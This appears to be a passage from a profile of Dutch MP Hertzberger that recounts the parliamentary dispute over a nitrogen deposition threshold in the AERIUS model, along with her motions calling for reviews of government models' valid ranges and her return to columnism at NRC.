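The provinces had begun their own study of a threshold in December 2023, and the minister wanted to wait for it before consulting the Council of State. Researchers from the University of Amsterdam and TNO then reported that a threshold was not yet legally possible and needed more research. Holman called this very disappointing, according to Agraaf's *Kamer wil van kabinet voor december weten wanneer het stikstofondergrens*. In September 2024, Holman and Vedder noted in *Motie van de leden Holman en Vedder* (2024) that the government had still not carried out the earlier motion.

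By then the plan had a more detailed scientific defence. In *Expertoordeel onderbouwing beoordelingsdrempel bij project-specifieke berekeningen van stikstofdeposities* (2024), Arthur Petersen of University College London argues that every model has a range within which its results are reliable enough for a given purpose, and that officials should not use results outside it. He concludes that AERIUS cannot link nitrogen deposition of less than 1 mol to an individual source with enough certainty. His paper updates a text he wrote in 2023 for the think tank De Nieuwe Denktank, whose report was one of the three the motion cited, so it does not independently confirm the original case.

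Critics could make their case without disputing Petersen's account of the model. In *Motie van het lid Beckerman c.s.* (2025), Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party cited RIVM's conclusion that a contribution too small to detect may still exist, and Petersen's own expectation that a higher threshold would lead to more emissions. She wanted the government to keep a register of all the nitrogen that stayed below the threshold.

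The agriculture ministry considered this impossible. In March 2025 its nitrogen department, the Directoraat Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof, explained in *Nota uitvoering moties debat stikstofontwikkelingen* that such a register would attribute small amounts of deposition to individual projects, even though the case for the threshold was that nobody could do so reliably. The ministry wanted to monitor total deposition instead. This is consistent, but it means nobody would know which exempt projects had caused an increase.

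The ministry also summarised a study in which the provinces did not expect total nitrogen deposition in 2030 to exceed existing forecasts, because other rules also limit how far farms and industry can grow. Deposition might fall more slowly, however, and exempt projects could still do local damage, especially when several stood close to a nature area that already received too much nitrogen. The threshold therefore seems riskier for particular heaths and dunes than for the country as a whole.

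The legal problem remained, because EU law allows a project only if the authorities are certain that it will not damage a protected area, and a result that the model cannot distinguish from zero may not be zero. The ministry answered that officials cannot hold a project responsible for nitrogen they cannot trace to it, and that the state must deal with the total. Only a court could decide whether that satisfied the law, and the ministry expected a case to take a year to a year and a half.

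In February 2025 the House had voted, against the minister's wishes, to use the threshold only once it was certain to hold up legally, as Pig Business reported in *Kamer wil dat Wiersma werk maakt van stikstofreductie*. This spared farmers and builders the risk of starting projects that a court might later declare illegal, but it prolonged the wait for people whose projects would have fallen below 1 mol. They included farmers who had followed earlier rules and lost their legal protection when the Council of State struck those rules down in 2019.

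In July 2026, two and a half years after the House adopted the 2023 motion, AERIUS still used the threshold of 0.005 mol, according to Boomsma's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Boomsma c.s.* (2026). The motion's supporters no longer all asked for the same number. Diederik Boomsma, who had worked on nitrogen with Hertzberger in the NSC group, now argued for 0.5 mol and said that scientists broadly agreed on that figure. In the same week BBB's Caroline van der Plas, who had signed the 2023 motion, asked for 1 mol in the October update of AERIUS (*Motie van het lid Van der Plas*, 2026).

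### Values and algorithms

Hertzberger writes in her profile on the House's website that she wants to make policy more humane by putting values above "the output of algorithms, data and hard science". She does not say which algorithms she means or what should happen when values conflict.

In a more specific proposal on 20 June 2024, *Motie van het lid Hertzberger* (2024), she asked the government to review every model and calculation tool on which it based decisions and to report by the end of the year. The review was to check whether each tool had a defined range of valid use, whether officials stayed within that range and whether they took the remaining uncertainty into account.

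She gave AERIUS as an example, writing that it greatly overestimates how much ammonia settles on land in dry weather and that researchers cannot calibrate it with measurements. An overestimate is a different fault from a lack of precision, and a threshold would not correct it, because results for large projects would still be too high. A second motion she submitted that day, *Motie van het lid Hertzberger c.s.*, asked for a tailored solution for fishing boats. They needed a nature permit before 2025, but AERIUS was unsuitable for calculating their emissions and no consultancy was willing to assess them.

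These motions call for checks on whether a model is reliable. That is a demand for better science, which a scientist could support without giving values priority. The aim in her profile goes further, because values could outweigh a model's result even when it is correct. Even if AERIUS could trace every gram of nitrogen, parliament would still have to decide how much heath to give up for new houses. But the law that protects the heath also expresses a value, so putting values first does not by itself favour builders or farmers.

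Neither the profile nor the motions mention AI. AERIUS uses physical equations to calculate how substances move through the air and does not learn from data. Hertzberger's criticism of it therefore does not show what she thinks of ChatGPT or other recent AI.

### Back at NRC

Hertzberger was a columnist again by the summer of 2026. On 27 August NRC published her column *Onze ángst voor geweld is het echte probleem* ("Our fear of violence is the real problem"). The Next Speaker also offers her as a keynote speaker and moderator on subjects ranging from food technology to religion and ideology. It says she still does research on the microbiome and women's health.
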